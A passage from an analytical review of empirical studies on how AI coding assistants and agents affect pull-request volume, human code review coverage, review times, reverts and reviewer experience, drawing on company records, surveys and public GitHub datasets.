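The larger part of the 1.46 estimate is less well supported. On the log scale, where the total is 0.38, the jump at adoption accounts for only 0.11, a gain of about 12%. The rest comes from accumulated use, where each doubling of a developer's AI-written lines goes with about 1.7% more pull requests. But someone who ships more code for any reason also accumulates AI-written lines faster. The researchers count lines only up to the previous month, which keeps the same month's work from appearing on both sides of the equation but doesn't solve the problem if a productive stretch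 lasts half a year. They call this part an association. Its size also depends somewhat on the formula, and other ways of including accumulated use give totals between 1.40 and 1.59.

Growth that looks like learning could also come from better models. Anthropic released three new models during the study, and the researchers tested whether AI users pulled further ahead of non-users after each one. They found no significant change, but by the last release there were hardly any non-users left to compare with.

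Stricter methods give smaller estimates of the effect. The figures below are averages over all the months after adoption, so they are lower than the 1.46 for April 2026 and comparable only with each other.

| Method | Average effect of adoption on monthly pull requests |
|---|---|
| One before-and-after term for the mandate | 1.42 times |
| Separate term for every calendar month | 1.22 times |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna: compares only with developers who have not yet adopted | 1.18 times (not significant) |
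| Borusyak imputation: predicts output without AI from months before adoption and from non-users | 1.14 times (weakly significant) |

The last two methods leave earlier adopters out of the comparison group. If the effect of AI grows over time, this should have raised the estimate, but the estimate fell. The authors think this happened because almost everyone had adopted AI by early 2026, and the few who had not were also opening many more pull requests. These methods treat that increase as what would have happened to everyone without AI, so they attribute less of the overall increase to AI.

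Whether this is too strict depends on why the remaining non-users sped up. If they were using AI tools that the logs missed, the strict methods understate the effect. If the target had led everyone to open more pull requests, those methods are more accurate. He and colleagues tracked output month by month after adoption and estimate that AI increased it to about 1.2 to 1.4 times its previous level, depending on the method. The 1.46 estimate is near the top of the plausible range, and AI appears to account for only part of the doubling at the company.

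### Whether more pull requests meant more work

Although a target that counts pull requests gives people a reason to split their work into smaller ones, He and colleagues found little sign that they did. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share of pull requests with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Longer hours explain only a small part of the gain, since extra active days account for at most about a fifth of it.

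None of this shows that the company got twice as much useful software, because AI tools may write longer code for the same task. The researchers had no access to the issue tracker or release records. An earlier version of Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), dated August, did include such records and covered 718 firms. Firms that adopted coding agents produced 23% more pull requests but showed no significant increase in completed tasks or projects, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

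A larger study, *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks of 2025. The same engineer completed 40.5% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot heavily than in weeks when they didn't use it, for the same amount of time spent in code editors and browsers. Heavy use of Microsoft's AI tools for documents and meetings showed almost no such relationship, which makes it less likely that engineers were simply working harder in those weeks. Engineers may still use Copilot more in weeks when their tasks suit it.

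The similarity between 40.5% and 46% is partly accidental. Heilman and colleagues compare weeks of heavy use with weeks of none and hold working time constant, whereas the 46% describes output after adoption and lets working time vary. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), a later Microsoft study, comes closer to measuring the effect of adoption. It estimates that engineers who took up Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. Those engineers already had other forms of Copilot, so the 24% is the gain from adding agents to existing tools.

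Heilman and colleagues also found that engineers reviewed more of their coworkers' pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot heavily, so writing more code did not lead them to review less. The count does not measure how careful those reviews were.

### Where the extra review load went

The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, partly because there were more developers. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Pull requests also got longer, so the number of lines per reviewer rose even more.

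He and colleagues report changes in how pull requests were handled, giving the figures as shares of all pull requests opened by people, whether or not they were merged.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A substantive review (human, with a written comment) | about 39% | about 21% |
| A silent approval only | about 50% | about 50% |
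| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell by 21 percentage points, and a drop in substantive reviews accounts for nearly all of that decline. Among the pull requests that people did review, the share with written comments fell from about 44% (39 / 89) to about 31% (21 / 68).

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is what one would expect if people have a fixed amount of time for careful review and simply approve the rest.

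A more favourable explanation is that reviewers may read just as closely but have less to add when the AI tool has already pointed out the obvious problems. At least 52% of pull requests must have had both kinds of review, since 84% had an AI review and 68% a human one. The company's records include no measure like Meta's Eyeball Time, so they don't show how much of the change is lost attention and how much is work the AI reviewer had already done. But this explanation can't account for the pull requests that no person reviewed, whose share rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of pull requests tripled.

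Some of the decline was also due to company policy. Late in the study, the company began sending pull requests through AI-driven review and automatic approval. So the share of human reviews can fall because the company decided that certain changes don't need a human reviewer, as well as because reviewers can't keep up. The study doesn't estimate how much of the decline AI adoption caused.

### Why average waits hardly grew

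Average review time at the company rose by about 12% when developers adopted AI, even though the review load doubled and their pull requests became about 37% larger. By contrast, Faros reported that mean review time tripled, and the Harvard data showed a 49% rise at firms using agents.

Difference-in-differences could miss part of the effect because the queue is shared. But review times should then have risen for everyone after the mandate, and the same model shows no general increase.

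The supplement to He and colleagues' study offers a better explanation. Across all merged pull requests, the 90th percentile of time from first commit to merge rose through 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. For pull requests with a substantive human review, however, it rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak of about 114 hours, and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The share of merged pull requests that received such a review fell from a peak of about 48% before the mandate to about 21%.

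The average review time can fall even if no kind of review gets faster. Suppose that pull requests with written comments take 60 hours and all others take 10. If 48% get comments, the average is 34 hours. If the commented ones then slow to 70 hours but their share drops to 21%, the average falls to about 23 hours.

Substantive reviews may have slowed partly because reviewers now save their comments for difficult changes, which would take longer to review even if no other pull requests were waiting. Monthly figures for the slowest tenth are also noisy. Neither problem affects the finding that a smaller share of pull requests received a written comment.

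The study also compares individual AI-labeled and unlabeled pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the labeled ones differed as follows:

| Measure | AI-labelled pull requests |
|---|---|
| First commit to opening | 3% shorter |
| Time to first human review | 15% longer |
| First human review to merge | 20% longer |
| Total time, first commit to merge | 22% longer |
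| Human comments | 9% more |
| Rounds of review | no clear difference |
| Chance of a human review | no clear difference |

He and colleagues interpret the longer reviews as greater engagement by reviewers, because the AI-labelled changes drew more comments without going through more rounds of correction. This goes a little beyond the data, since a 9% increase in comments is small and the interval between first review and merge is mostly waiting. Reviewers may have just returned to these pull requests later. If developers used AI more for complicated tasks, that complexity could also partly explain the longer reviews. Automatic approval had the opposite effect, shortening the waits for a growing share of pull requests near the end of the study.

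### Stable reverts and what they can miss

Although review became thinner, the share of pull requests that developers merged stayed about the same, and the revert rate was flat or slightly lower. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no acute collapse in quality. Every pull request at this company goes live automatically, so serious faults should have surfaced quickly.

By the model's estimate, each developer at April 2026 levels of AI use had about 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The revert rate therefore fell by about a fifth while users of the software faced more changes that someone had to undo, which is the dilution that He and colleagues describe.

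After the mandate, AI-labelled pull requests had a revert rate 6.7 percentage points lower than those without the label. That gap is surprisingly large, because reverts made up only about 3% of all pull requests before the mandate, judging by the counts for the other types. It may have more to do with which changes lacked the label than with the quality of AI-written code. The authors warn that safer changes may be more likely to get the label.

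Bug fixes rose while the revert rate fell. The researchers classified pull requests by title and branch name, and found that bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or there may have been more new bugs to fix. AI tools also write more regular titles, which makes their bug fixes easier to identify, but bug fixes still grew faster when the researchers counted only pull requests with recognisable titles.

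To look for new faults more directly, the researchers checked whether the author of a merged pull request opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week. This happened after 45.5% of pull requests on average, and 5.3 percentage points more often after those with the AI label. Because people who use AI a lot open more pull requests of every kind, the researchers ran the same test on new features as a placebo, since faulty code should not lead to more features. Features also followed AI-labelled pull requests more often, by 4.8 points. The researchers estimated that the gap for bug fixes exceeded the gap for features by only 0.3 points after 7 days and 0.6 after 14, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

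This is mildly reassuring about AI-written code, but it provides almost no evidence about the effect of thinner review. AI-labelled and other pull requests were about equally likely to get a human review, so both went through the same weakened process. If that process let more faults through from both groups equally, the difference between them would stay at zero. Only the trend over time could reveal that increase, and the study tracks the trend mainly through reverts.

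Other research shows that reverts are a poor measure of defects. *ReDef* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 22 large C and C++ projects and found that about 430,000 of 3.37 million fix-related commits, or roughly 13%, were reverts. When Nam and colleagues looked for reverts that clearly pointed to a defect, they discarded about half of their 6,257 candidates, mostly because developers had not explained the reason for the revert well enough. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) leaves reverts out of its main results because they can result from a redesign or other maintenance.

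Rapid growth may make reverts even less informative. Undoing a change is simple as long as nobody has built on it. When three times as many changes arrive, later work is more likely to depend on a faulty one, which makes it easier to fix the fault in place than to revert the change. The revert rate could then stay stable while the number of faults rises.

### What one AI-friendly company can show

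The company doubled its output of pull requests, let a third of them go without human review, and saw no obvious rise in reverts over the following months. This one case is enough to show that such growth can happen without an endless review queue or an immediate collapse in quality.

This company's results are much weaker evidence about how large the effects are elsewhere. Even within the company, adoption raised output by about 44% in newer repositories and by a statistically insignificant 12% in those from before 2022. A bank or an airline with decades of old code could adopt the same tools and see a much smaller increase in code to review.

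The mandate also makes it hard to isolate AI's effect on review. The official measure counted merged pull requests and gave no credit for careful reading, so a colleague who approved quickly helped everyone reach the target. That incentive may explain some of the silent approvals. He and colleagues suggest comparing the company with similar firms that adopted AI without an official output target, which would help separate the effect of AI from that of the mandate.

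The company was also free to change its review rules. Where regulation or internal policy requires a person to approve every change, review coverage can't drop to 68%, so the same growth in volume would have to lead to longer waits, more reviewers or quicker approvals.

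## What reviewers say has changed

Activity records can show that a reviewer approved a change without comment, but not why. Newman and colleagues interviewed and then surveyed reviewers at one large software company, conducting 24 interviews and collecting 2,590 usable survey responses. They do not name the company, but three of the four authors work at Microsoft and the fourth did the research as an intern there.

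### Who answered

Most of the interviewees were unusually busy reviewers. Newman and colleagues found 17 of the 24 by working down a list of the people who had commented on the most pull requests in two large repositories. They then based the survey questions on themes from the interviews and sent the survey to a broader group.

The researchers randomly sampled 50,000 people who had posted a comment on the company's development platform in the previous six weeks. They e-mailed the survey to 28,130 of them in waves and collected answers from 29 July to 21 August 2026. The response rate was 9%, including people who stopped partway, and 6% finished the questionnaire.

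Far fewer people answered the questions about change. About 40% of respondents were asked about review problems, and the rest were asked about using AI for review. Only people who had worked professionally before AI-assisted authoring could compare the two periods, and each of them saw a random half of the detailed comparison questions. Each problem therefore received between 242 and 317 answers. With that many answers, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, provided that the people who replied resemble those who didn't.

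The people who responded may not represent all reviewers. Of those who replied, 56% said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. If people who found it harder were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the true shares would be about 39% and 31%. The bias could also run the other way, because overwhelmed reviewers have little time for a fifteen-minute questionnaire. The sample also leaves out anyone who approved changes for six weeks without posting a comment, and their reviewing may have changed the most.

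### Larger changes and hurried reviews

Respondents said whether they encountered each problem below more or less often than before AI-assisted authoring. The last column shows how many people in a larger group (638 to 905 per question) now encounter the problem about half the time or more.

| Problem | More often | Less often | Half the time or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% | 47% |
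| The reviewer felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% | 41% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% | 35% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% | 24% |
| A poor explanation cost the reviewer extra time | 42% | 25% | 34% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% | 27% |
| Evidence of adequate testing was missing | 34% | 34% | 40% |
| The code did not follow the project's conventions | 33% | 34% | 33% |
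| The team merged a change that the respondent had wanted to review | 19% | 14% | 15% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% | 33% |

The results for size, time pressure and thoroughness have the strongest statistical support. Newman and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also weighs how strongly people answered, and all three results had p-values below 0.001. The evidence was weaker for subtly incorrect code (p = 0.02) and for authors who could not explain a change (p = 0.03). If only the number of people on each side is counted, a split of 49% to 26% would be very unlikely to arise by chance in a group this size. The weaker Wilcoxon result suggests that the people who answered "less" tended to answer more emphatically.

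The question about thoroughness measures the gap between the review someone gave and the one they wanted to give. A larger code change can widen that gap even if the reviewer spends as long as before. Still, the answers are consistent with the drop in written review comments that He et al. found in another company's records.

The interviews suggest where the pressure comes from. One developer said that authors in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review". Another mentioned needing to merge three pull requests a week, a target that, like the mandate at He and colleagues' company, doesn't count reading other people's work. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an October report from the toolmaker JetBrains in which teams also reported pressure on reviewers.

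Writing code with AI can also make each review more work, even if the volume stays the same. Reviewers used to save time by reading less closely when they trusted the author. One interviewee said this no longer works because a reviewer can't tell how much a good engineer engaged with the code before submitting it, so every change needs as much scrutiny as an intern's. Others described asking the author about the code and learning only that the AI tool had written it that way.

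In the other part of the survey, 78% of respondents said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made them worse. 68% said it had made them faster at reviewing, and 11% said slower. These answers are compatible with those on thoroughness, because AI can improve each review while the number and size of changes grow faster than the help it gives. Using AI for review was not associated with less difficulty in keeping up. After relying on AI, 46% worried about half the time or more that their own review was insufficient.

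### Problems that did not get worse

Reviewers reported no clear change in missing evidence of testing, unconventional code, or merges without a wanted review. They complained less often about authors repeating the same kinds of mistakes, failing to address comments, and showing little respect for the reviewer's time. These results make their reports of other problems getting worse more credible, because respondents who simply disliked AI-written code would probably have said that everything got worse.

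The interviewees were more negative, describing repeated mistakes and mishandled comments as growing problems and complaining about tests that checked nothing useful. Newman and colleagues point out that the interviewees had much heavier review loads, and that one of their repositories contains a lot of old code, on which AI tools are less reliable. The averages may therefore hide a smaller group of reviewers whose experience is considerably worse.

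Far more people said that missing context in descriptions had become less common than said it had become more common, but authors now fail to explain their changes more often. Both can be true, because an AI tool can write a full description of a change that its author has barely read. This is a problem for anyone measuring review quality from records, because a well-written description used to be some evidence that the author understood the change.

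The result on merges seems to conflict with the company records in He and colleagues' study, where the share of pull requests without a human review rose from 11% to 32%. But Newman and colleagues asked only about changes that respondents had wanted to review. Their question therefore missed changes that reviewers were glad to skip or never heard about, and interviewees said they usually noticed such merges only afterwards.

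### A shift toward design and intent

In the survey, 71% of respondents agreed that their reviewing had moved toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. This may be the survey's most encouraging result, because if AI tools catch small errors before a person looks, reviewers can focus on questions the tools handle badly. Several interviewees described their work this way.

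Others described the same shift as a way to cope. One said they stayed at the top level and had to pick what to focus on because there were so many pull requests. In the survey, 57% reported being selective about which parts of a pull request they pay attention to, and 41% reported assessing a change up front to decide whether to review it in depth, wait for the author or skip it. The 57% figure does not separate reviewers who read only for design because AI has dealt with the details from those who do so for lack of time. Whether the shift is safe depends on how well the AI tools cover the details, and 54% of those asked said AI comments missed some of the important issues about half the time or more.

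Part of the shift may also come from design work that used to happen earlier. More respondents agreed than disagreed (44% against 20%) that authors now discuss design with them less in advance. (These figures are from the paper's table. Its text gives 56% against 15%, apparently by mistake, as those are the figures for a neighbouring question.) Reviewers then first see the design in the finished code, when it is harder to change.

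Of 322 respondents, 62% agreed that review now feels less like mentoring, while 19% disagreed. Half found it less valuable for learning new ways to code, and 28% disagreed. Opinion was split on whether it had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing. Reviewing left 56% feeling more mentally drained than before, and 53% had less patience and focus for it.

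### Hours spent and defects missed

Asking people about pressure and fatigue is a reasonable way to measure them, because they are experiences, but it works much less well for time. Newman and colleagues report a current median of 6 to 10 hours of review a week, but have no figure from before AI-assisted authoring to compare it with. Of the respondents, 34% said they had allocated more time to reviewing, without saying how much, and people remember their own working hours poorly. The survey therefore supports the claim that review has become more burdensome, but gives no estimate of how many more hours it takes.

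Surveys like this cannot measure missed defects, because reviewers can report only the faults that someone noticed. Suppose a reviewer used to receive 10 subtly incorrect changes a month and caught 8, but now receives 20 and catches 10. The reviewer would truthfully report seeing more subtly incorrect code, and the number missed would have risen from 2 to 10. If the reviewer instead caught 19 of the 20, the answer would be the same, but the number missed would have fallen to 1.

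### How people say they treat AI-authored pull requests

Two companion papers from October 2026 almost certainly describe the same people answering one questionnaire, so their agreement is not extra evidence. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports how practitioners decide which AI-authored pull requests deserve their time, and *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers trust and evidence. Both began with 261 responses and kept 239, from people in 31 countries. They also give identical numbers for each of the largest countries and the same ethics approval number.

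The researchers e-mailed reviewers in public projects, including projects known to receive pull requests from coding agents, and also advertised on LinkedIn. They had 3,873 e-mail addresses, so the e-mail response rate was below 7% even if every response came that way. Respondents had plenty of relevant experience, and about half had reviewed more than 40 AI-authored pull requests, defined here as those the respondent perceived as mostly AI-generated.

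Most respondents (77.8%) said they have had more pull requests to review since AI-generated ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. This extends the finding on volume beyond the single company that Newman and colleagues studied. Public projects also have little control over who sends them code, and about a quarter of respondents described low-effort AI-generated submissions from newcomers as a major problem.

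In LinearB's records, agent-written pull requests waited about five times as long for a reviewer as unassisted ones. The respondents' answers suggest that some of this delay may be deliberate rather than the result of a backlog. Of the respondents, 13.4% said they now review AI-authored pull requests last. Nearly two-thirds said a vague or generic AI-written description makes them more likely to postpone or skip a review, and about half said the same of a very large change that the author had not divided up.

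Respondents said they divide their review time differently for human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. They ranked eight activities from 1 (most time) to 8 (least time). Running the code or otherwise trying it out rose from seventh place for human-authored pull requests to fifth for AI-authored ones, with mean ranks of 5.98 and 4.91. Understanding the author's intent from the description fell from first place to fourth, and writing feedback fell from sixth to last.

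The ranks show the relative order of the eight activities, not the minutes spent on each. They add up to 36, so one activity can rise only if others fall. A reviewer who spends ten more minutes running the code and the same time as before on feedback could still report that feedback had moved down. Respondents reported about the same number of ways of checking difficult logic for both kinds of pull request, so the survey suggests a different mix of work but can't show whether the total has grown.

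Respondents also described themselves as stricter with AI-authored code. If they couldn't verify part of a change in time, 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored pull request until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one. For AI-authored code, 23.8% would most often treat tests of the risky behaviour as enough to approve it, compared with 41.0% for human-authored code, and more respondents wanted to reason through the critical cases themselves.

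This strictness may come partly from the questionnaire. Each question about human-written code appeared on the same page as the matching question about AI code and always came first, which encourages people to answer the second one differently. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests with an AI label were no more likely to receive a human review than others by the same author. By the end of that study, about 90% of pull requests carried the label, and a team would struggle to give that many extra scrutiny.

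### DORA's survey and Faros's objection

DORA's 2025 survey covers a far wider group but contains much less about review. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals, collected in June and July 2025, and on more than 100 hours of qualitative data. DeBellis and colleagues conclude that AI amplifies the strengths of good organisations and the problems of struggling ones.

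Baolin and Harvey's *Balancing AI tensions* reports that 90% of respondents used AI at work and more than 80% believed it had made them more productive, while 30% had little or no trust in the code it produced. Greater AI adoption was associated with more software delivery but also more instability, meaning failed releases and unplanned work to repair them. The paper's evidence on review comes from 1,110 written comments by Google engineers in the third quarter of 2025. Engineers complained about the effort of verifying AI output for every use of AI that the paper tabulated, and one wrote that the tools help people "churn out code that needs to be reviewed". These comments show that the problem existed, but not how common it was or how much extra work it caused.

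The 2025 edition appears to be the latest of DORA's annual surveys. In May 2026, DORA published a report on the return on investment from AI. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the report repeats the amplifier claim and describes a dip in productivity during the first one to three months of adoption.

Faros, whose records showed review times rising several-fold, disputes two of DORA's more reassuring findings. One is that people who used AI more were no more likely to report burnout or friction. In Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, the company argues that stalled tasks and the growing number of pull requests that each developer handles are signs of strain which surveys have yet to pick up. (Earlier in the same article, it calls developers' sentiment "pretty aligned with objective telemetry".)

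Surveys can detect this kind of strain if they include a question about it. A year after DORA's survey, 56% of Newman and colleagues' respondents said that reviewing drained them more than before. They answered a question about code review, whereas DORA asked about burnout in general, and a lot of AI-written code arrived in the year between. DORA's comparison could also have missed a real effect in 2025, because it compares people who use more AI with people who use less. Both groups review from the same queue, so the extra pull requests can tire them equally.

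DORA's respondents also noticed the decline in quality. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, sums up the result as better throughput, "often at the cost of stability". Faros's records similarly show more merged work and more bugs. On quality, the two sources differ mainly over how large the decline is, which an opinion survey is poorly suited to settle.

The second dispute is over whether good engineering practices protect against AI's downsides. DORA holds that they give some protection, while Faros' *What is AI Engineering?* states that "engineering maturity does not protect" against the decline in quality.

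The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because Faros reports percentage changes. Suppose a strong team has 10 bugs a month, a weak team has 100, and AI adoption raises both figures by 50%. The strong team then has 5 more bugs a month and the weak team has 50 more, so the gap between them grows from 90 to 135. A literal amplifier would raise everyone's figures by the same percentage in this way. Even so, the strong team's practices would not have prevented the increase.

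The two organisations also measure different things. Faros sorts companies by how well they performed before they adopted AI. DORA's account depends on practices that accompany AI use, such as working in small batches, which its survey linked to better product performance and less friction. In Faros's data, the size of pull requests grew by 51%, so some companies with excellent records may have given up small batches when they adopted AI. If so, their decline is weak evidence about teams that kept working in small batches.

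DORA's evidence has its own weakness, because the same person reports on a team's practices and its results. Someone who is happy at work may rate both too highly, which would make good practice look more effective than it is. To settle the question, researchers would have to use records like those of Faros to compare teams that kept their code changes small after adopting AI with teams that didn't, and report the number of bugs and incidents as well as percentage changes.

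## Public GitHub projects that receive pull requests from coding agents

Companies rarely let outsiders check their code review records, so much of the research on how people review agents' work uses one dataset of pull requests from public GitHub projects, where the full history is visible. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes this dataset, which contains 932,791 pull requests from five coding agents in 116,211 repositories, up to 1 August 2025. Most studies use a subset with fuller records of comments and reviews, which covers 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users, a rough measure of popularity).

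### How AIDev identifies agents' work

The dataset's creators searched GitHub for a different trace of each agent. The search rules below come from *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, and the counts for the popular repositories come from *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026).

| Agent | Trace | Pull requests in popular repositories |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Branch name starts with "codex/" | 21,799 |
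| GitHub Copilot | Branch name starts with "copilot/", opened by Copilot's account | 4,970 |
| Devin | Opened by Devin's bot account | 4,827 |
| Cursor | Branch name starts with "cursor/" | 1,541 |
| Claude Code | Text names Claude as co-author | 459 |

Codex, which launched in May 2025, accounts for 65% of the 33,596 pull requests. An average over all of them therefore mostly describes how people used Codex in its first eleven weeks.

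The rules also miss a lot of work by coding agents. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) note that Claude Code users can turn off the traces it leaves in commits, and Codex users can change the branch prefix. Using a much longer list of traces, they estimate that 22 to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026.

### Most agent pull requests drew no comment

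Duma and colleagues used AIDev to count who reviewed agents' pull requests. They then compared agent and human pull requests in the repositories that had both.

| | Agent, all popular repositories | Agent, shared repositories | Human, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed by AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
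| Reviewed by people and AI | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Reviewed by people only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |

In the popular repositories as a whole, people took part in the review of only 16% of agent pull requests. In the shared repositories, however, they took part about equally often for both kinds, at 30% for agents' and 31% for people's. The main difference there is that human pull requests were about three times as likely to have a review by people alone. (What adding an AI reviewer does to human review is a separate question, which this comparison can't answer.)

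The high overall rate of missing reviews comes mainly from repositories outside the shared set. Subtracting the second column from the first leaves 23,980 agent pull requests in those repositories, and 74% of them had no recorded review. AIDev's human sample comes from projects with at least 500 stars, so the shared repositories are probably more popular and have more people available to review. The overall rate of 61% therefore depends on where agents work as well as on how people treat agents' code.

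Duma and colleagues also define reviews too narrowly. They treat every pull request without a comment as unreviewed, even if a person approved it. They also seem to have left out some written reviews, because their total of 39,122 "reviews" exactly matches the number of general discussion comments in AIDev. The dataset stores 28,875 formal review verdicts and 19,450 comments on specific lines in separate tables.

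Counting formal reviews as well as comments doesn't change the overall picture much. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, counted both and found that 39.7% of the same pull requests received a review or comment from an account other than the author's. About 60% still had no visible response from anyone else. The split between human and AI reviewers is less certain, because Duma and colleagues' count would miss a person who only approved a change or commented on specific lines.

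### Pooled rates and the typical project

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) mainly build a theory of code review from blog posts and online discussions, but they also analysed 2,860 public repositories that had at least ten stars and had received pull requests from both agents and people. They identified agents by branch names, accounts and commit data. Their records run to February 2026, seven months later than AIDev's.

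In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests in this sample had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, close to the steady 14% for human pull requests. In the median project, however, the share was near zero for both groups in every month.

These figures can all be right. Suppose five projects merge 1,000 agent pull requests between them.

| Project | Merged | Without human review | Share |
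|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 480 | 60% |
| B | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| C, D and E | 60 each | 0 | 0% |

The pooled rate is 500 out of 1,000, or 50%. The median project has a rate of 0%, and the mean of the five projects' rates is 32%. The pooled rate measures how much agent-written code enters public software unreviewed. The median describes the typical project, and it can stay at zero while a few busy projects merge thousands of changes without review.

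A pooled trend can also depend on a single project. If project A started reviewing everything, the pooled rate would fall from 50% to 2%, but the median would not change. The improvement in Agarwal and colleagues' data was broader. The share of repositories that merged all their agent pull requests without human review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026.

Agarwal and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that projects at first merged agents' work unchecked and later reviewed it much like anyone else's. But more projects started using agents during those months, and these projects may have reviewed agents' work carefully from the start. Following the same projects over time would distinguish the two explanations. The researchers also contrast their result with a study in which individual reviewers approved more of agents' code and commented less over time. Both trends can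 occur together if more pull requests get a review but each review is less thorough.

Projects that skip reviews seem to choose which ones to skip. Among projects that merged some work without review, the rate of merging without review for agents' pull requests was 69% for tests, 41% for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. Skipping review of tests is questionable because people rely on tests to catch faults in other code.

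### Whether the person who started the agent counts as a reviewer

Agarwal and colleagues also recorded who discussed each merged pull request. The figures below are each project's shares averaged across projects, so small and large projects count equally.

| People in the discussion | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
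| One person other than the author | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Here, "the author" of an agent's pull request means the developer who started the agent. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer. If the agent is considered the author instead, the developer counts as independent, and 65.5% of agent pull requests had an independent human reviewer, compared with 48.0% of human ones. If the agent is considered only a tool, the developer is reviewing their own work, and the figure for agents is 25.4%.

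Agarwal and colleagues regard both definitions as defensible. A developer who carefully reads what an agent wrote provides a real check, but a comment in the discussion doesn't prove that they read it. The second definition is better for judging whether anyone else on the project understands the change. The improvement in coverage is also less impressive by that definition, because the share of pull requests reviewed only by their author declined much more slowly than the share with no human review.

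### Two-fifths of the variation lies between repositories

Agent pull requests merged faster than human ones in every month of Agarwal and colleagues' data. The median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to 2 or 3 hours in early 2026 for agents, and from about 5 hours to 8 hours for people.

A short median merge time can be consistent with LinearB's finding that agent-written pull requests wait about five times as long for a reviewer, because LinearB reported the 75th percentile. The median can be very short while the slowest quarter wait a long time, and agents' merge times fall into two groups. In AIDev's popular repositories, Russo found that 58% of merged agent pull requests merged within six minutes, while those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours.

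Russo also asked how much the wait depends on the project. In his example, one repository closes three agent pull requests after 1, 2 and 4 hours, and another closes three after 20, 40 and 80 hours. The median of all six is 12 hours and the mean is 24.5, but neither number describes either repository. If the slower repository closed three more after the same waits, the overall median would rise to 20 hours even though neither repository had slowed down.

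To measure this in real data, Russo used a multilevel model, which splits the variation in waiting time into two parts:

log(1 + hours) = effect of known characteristics + repository's own offset + remaining variation.

The known characteristics include the size of the change, the type of task, the agent and the project's popularity. The share of variation between repositories is then

variance of the offsets / (variance of the offsets + remaining variance).

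For agent pull requests in 392 repositories, that share was 0.39. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.52, and removing one unusual repository lowers it to 0.31. The wait is the time until someone merges or closes the pull request, so the estimate excludes pull requests that are still open.

Repositories also varied more in how long they took to merge or close agent pull requests than human ones. In 280 repositories with enough of both, the variance of the repository offsets was 1.09 for agent pull requests and 0.62 for human ones, a ratio of 1.76. Where waits last several hours, a repository one standard deviation slower than average takes about 2.8 times as long as the average one to merge or close a typical agent pull request, and about 2.2 times as long for a human one.

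Russo could not explain the difference in waits. Only 7 of 316 repositories had a written policy on agent contributions while they were receiving them, and the role of the person who started the agent explained little of the difference. Repositories also differed more in the size of agent pull requests than of human ones, and authors choose the size before any reviewer sees the change. Some of the difference in waits may therefore come from the kind of work that projects give to agents.

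These results make it risky to rank agents by average merge time. Of the 392 repositories, 285 received pull requests from only one agent, so comparing Codex with Copilot also means comparing the projects that use them.

Averages are also less precise than they would be if every pull request were independent. If 1,000 pull requests come from 100 repositories, ten from each, and the share of variance between repositories is 0.39, their average is about as precise as one from 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.39) = 222 independent pull requests. Duma and colleagues' significance tests treat every pull request as independent, so their very small p-value overstates the evidence that agents' pull requests get reviews slightly more often than people's in the shared repositories (71% against 65%).

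### Predicting which pull requests will take the most effort

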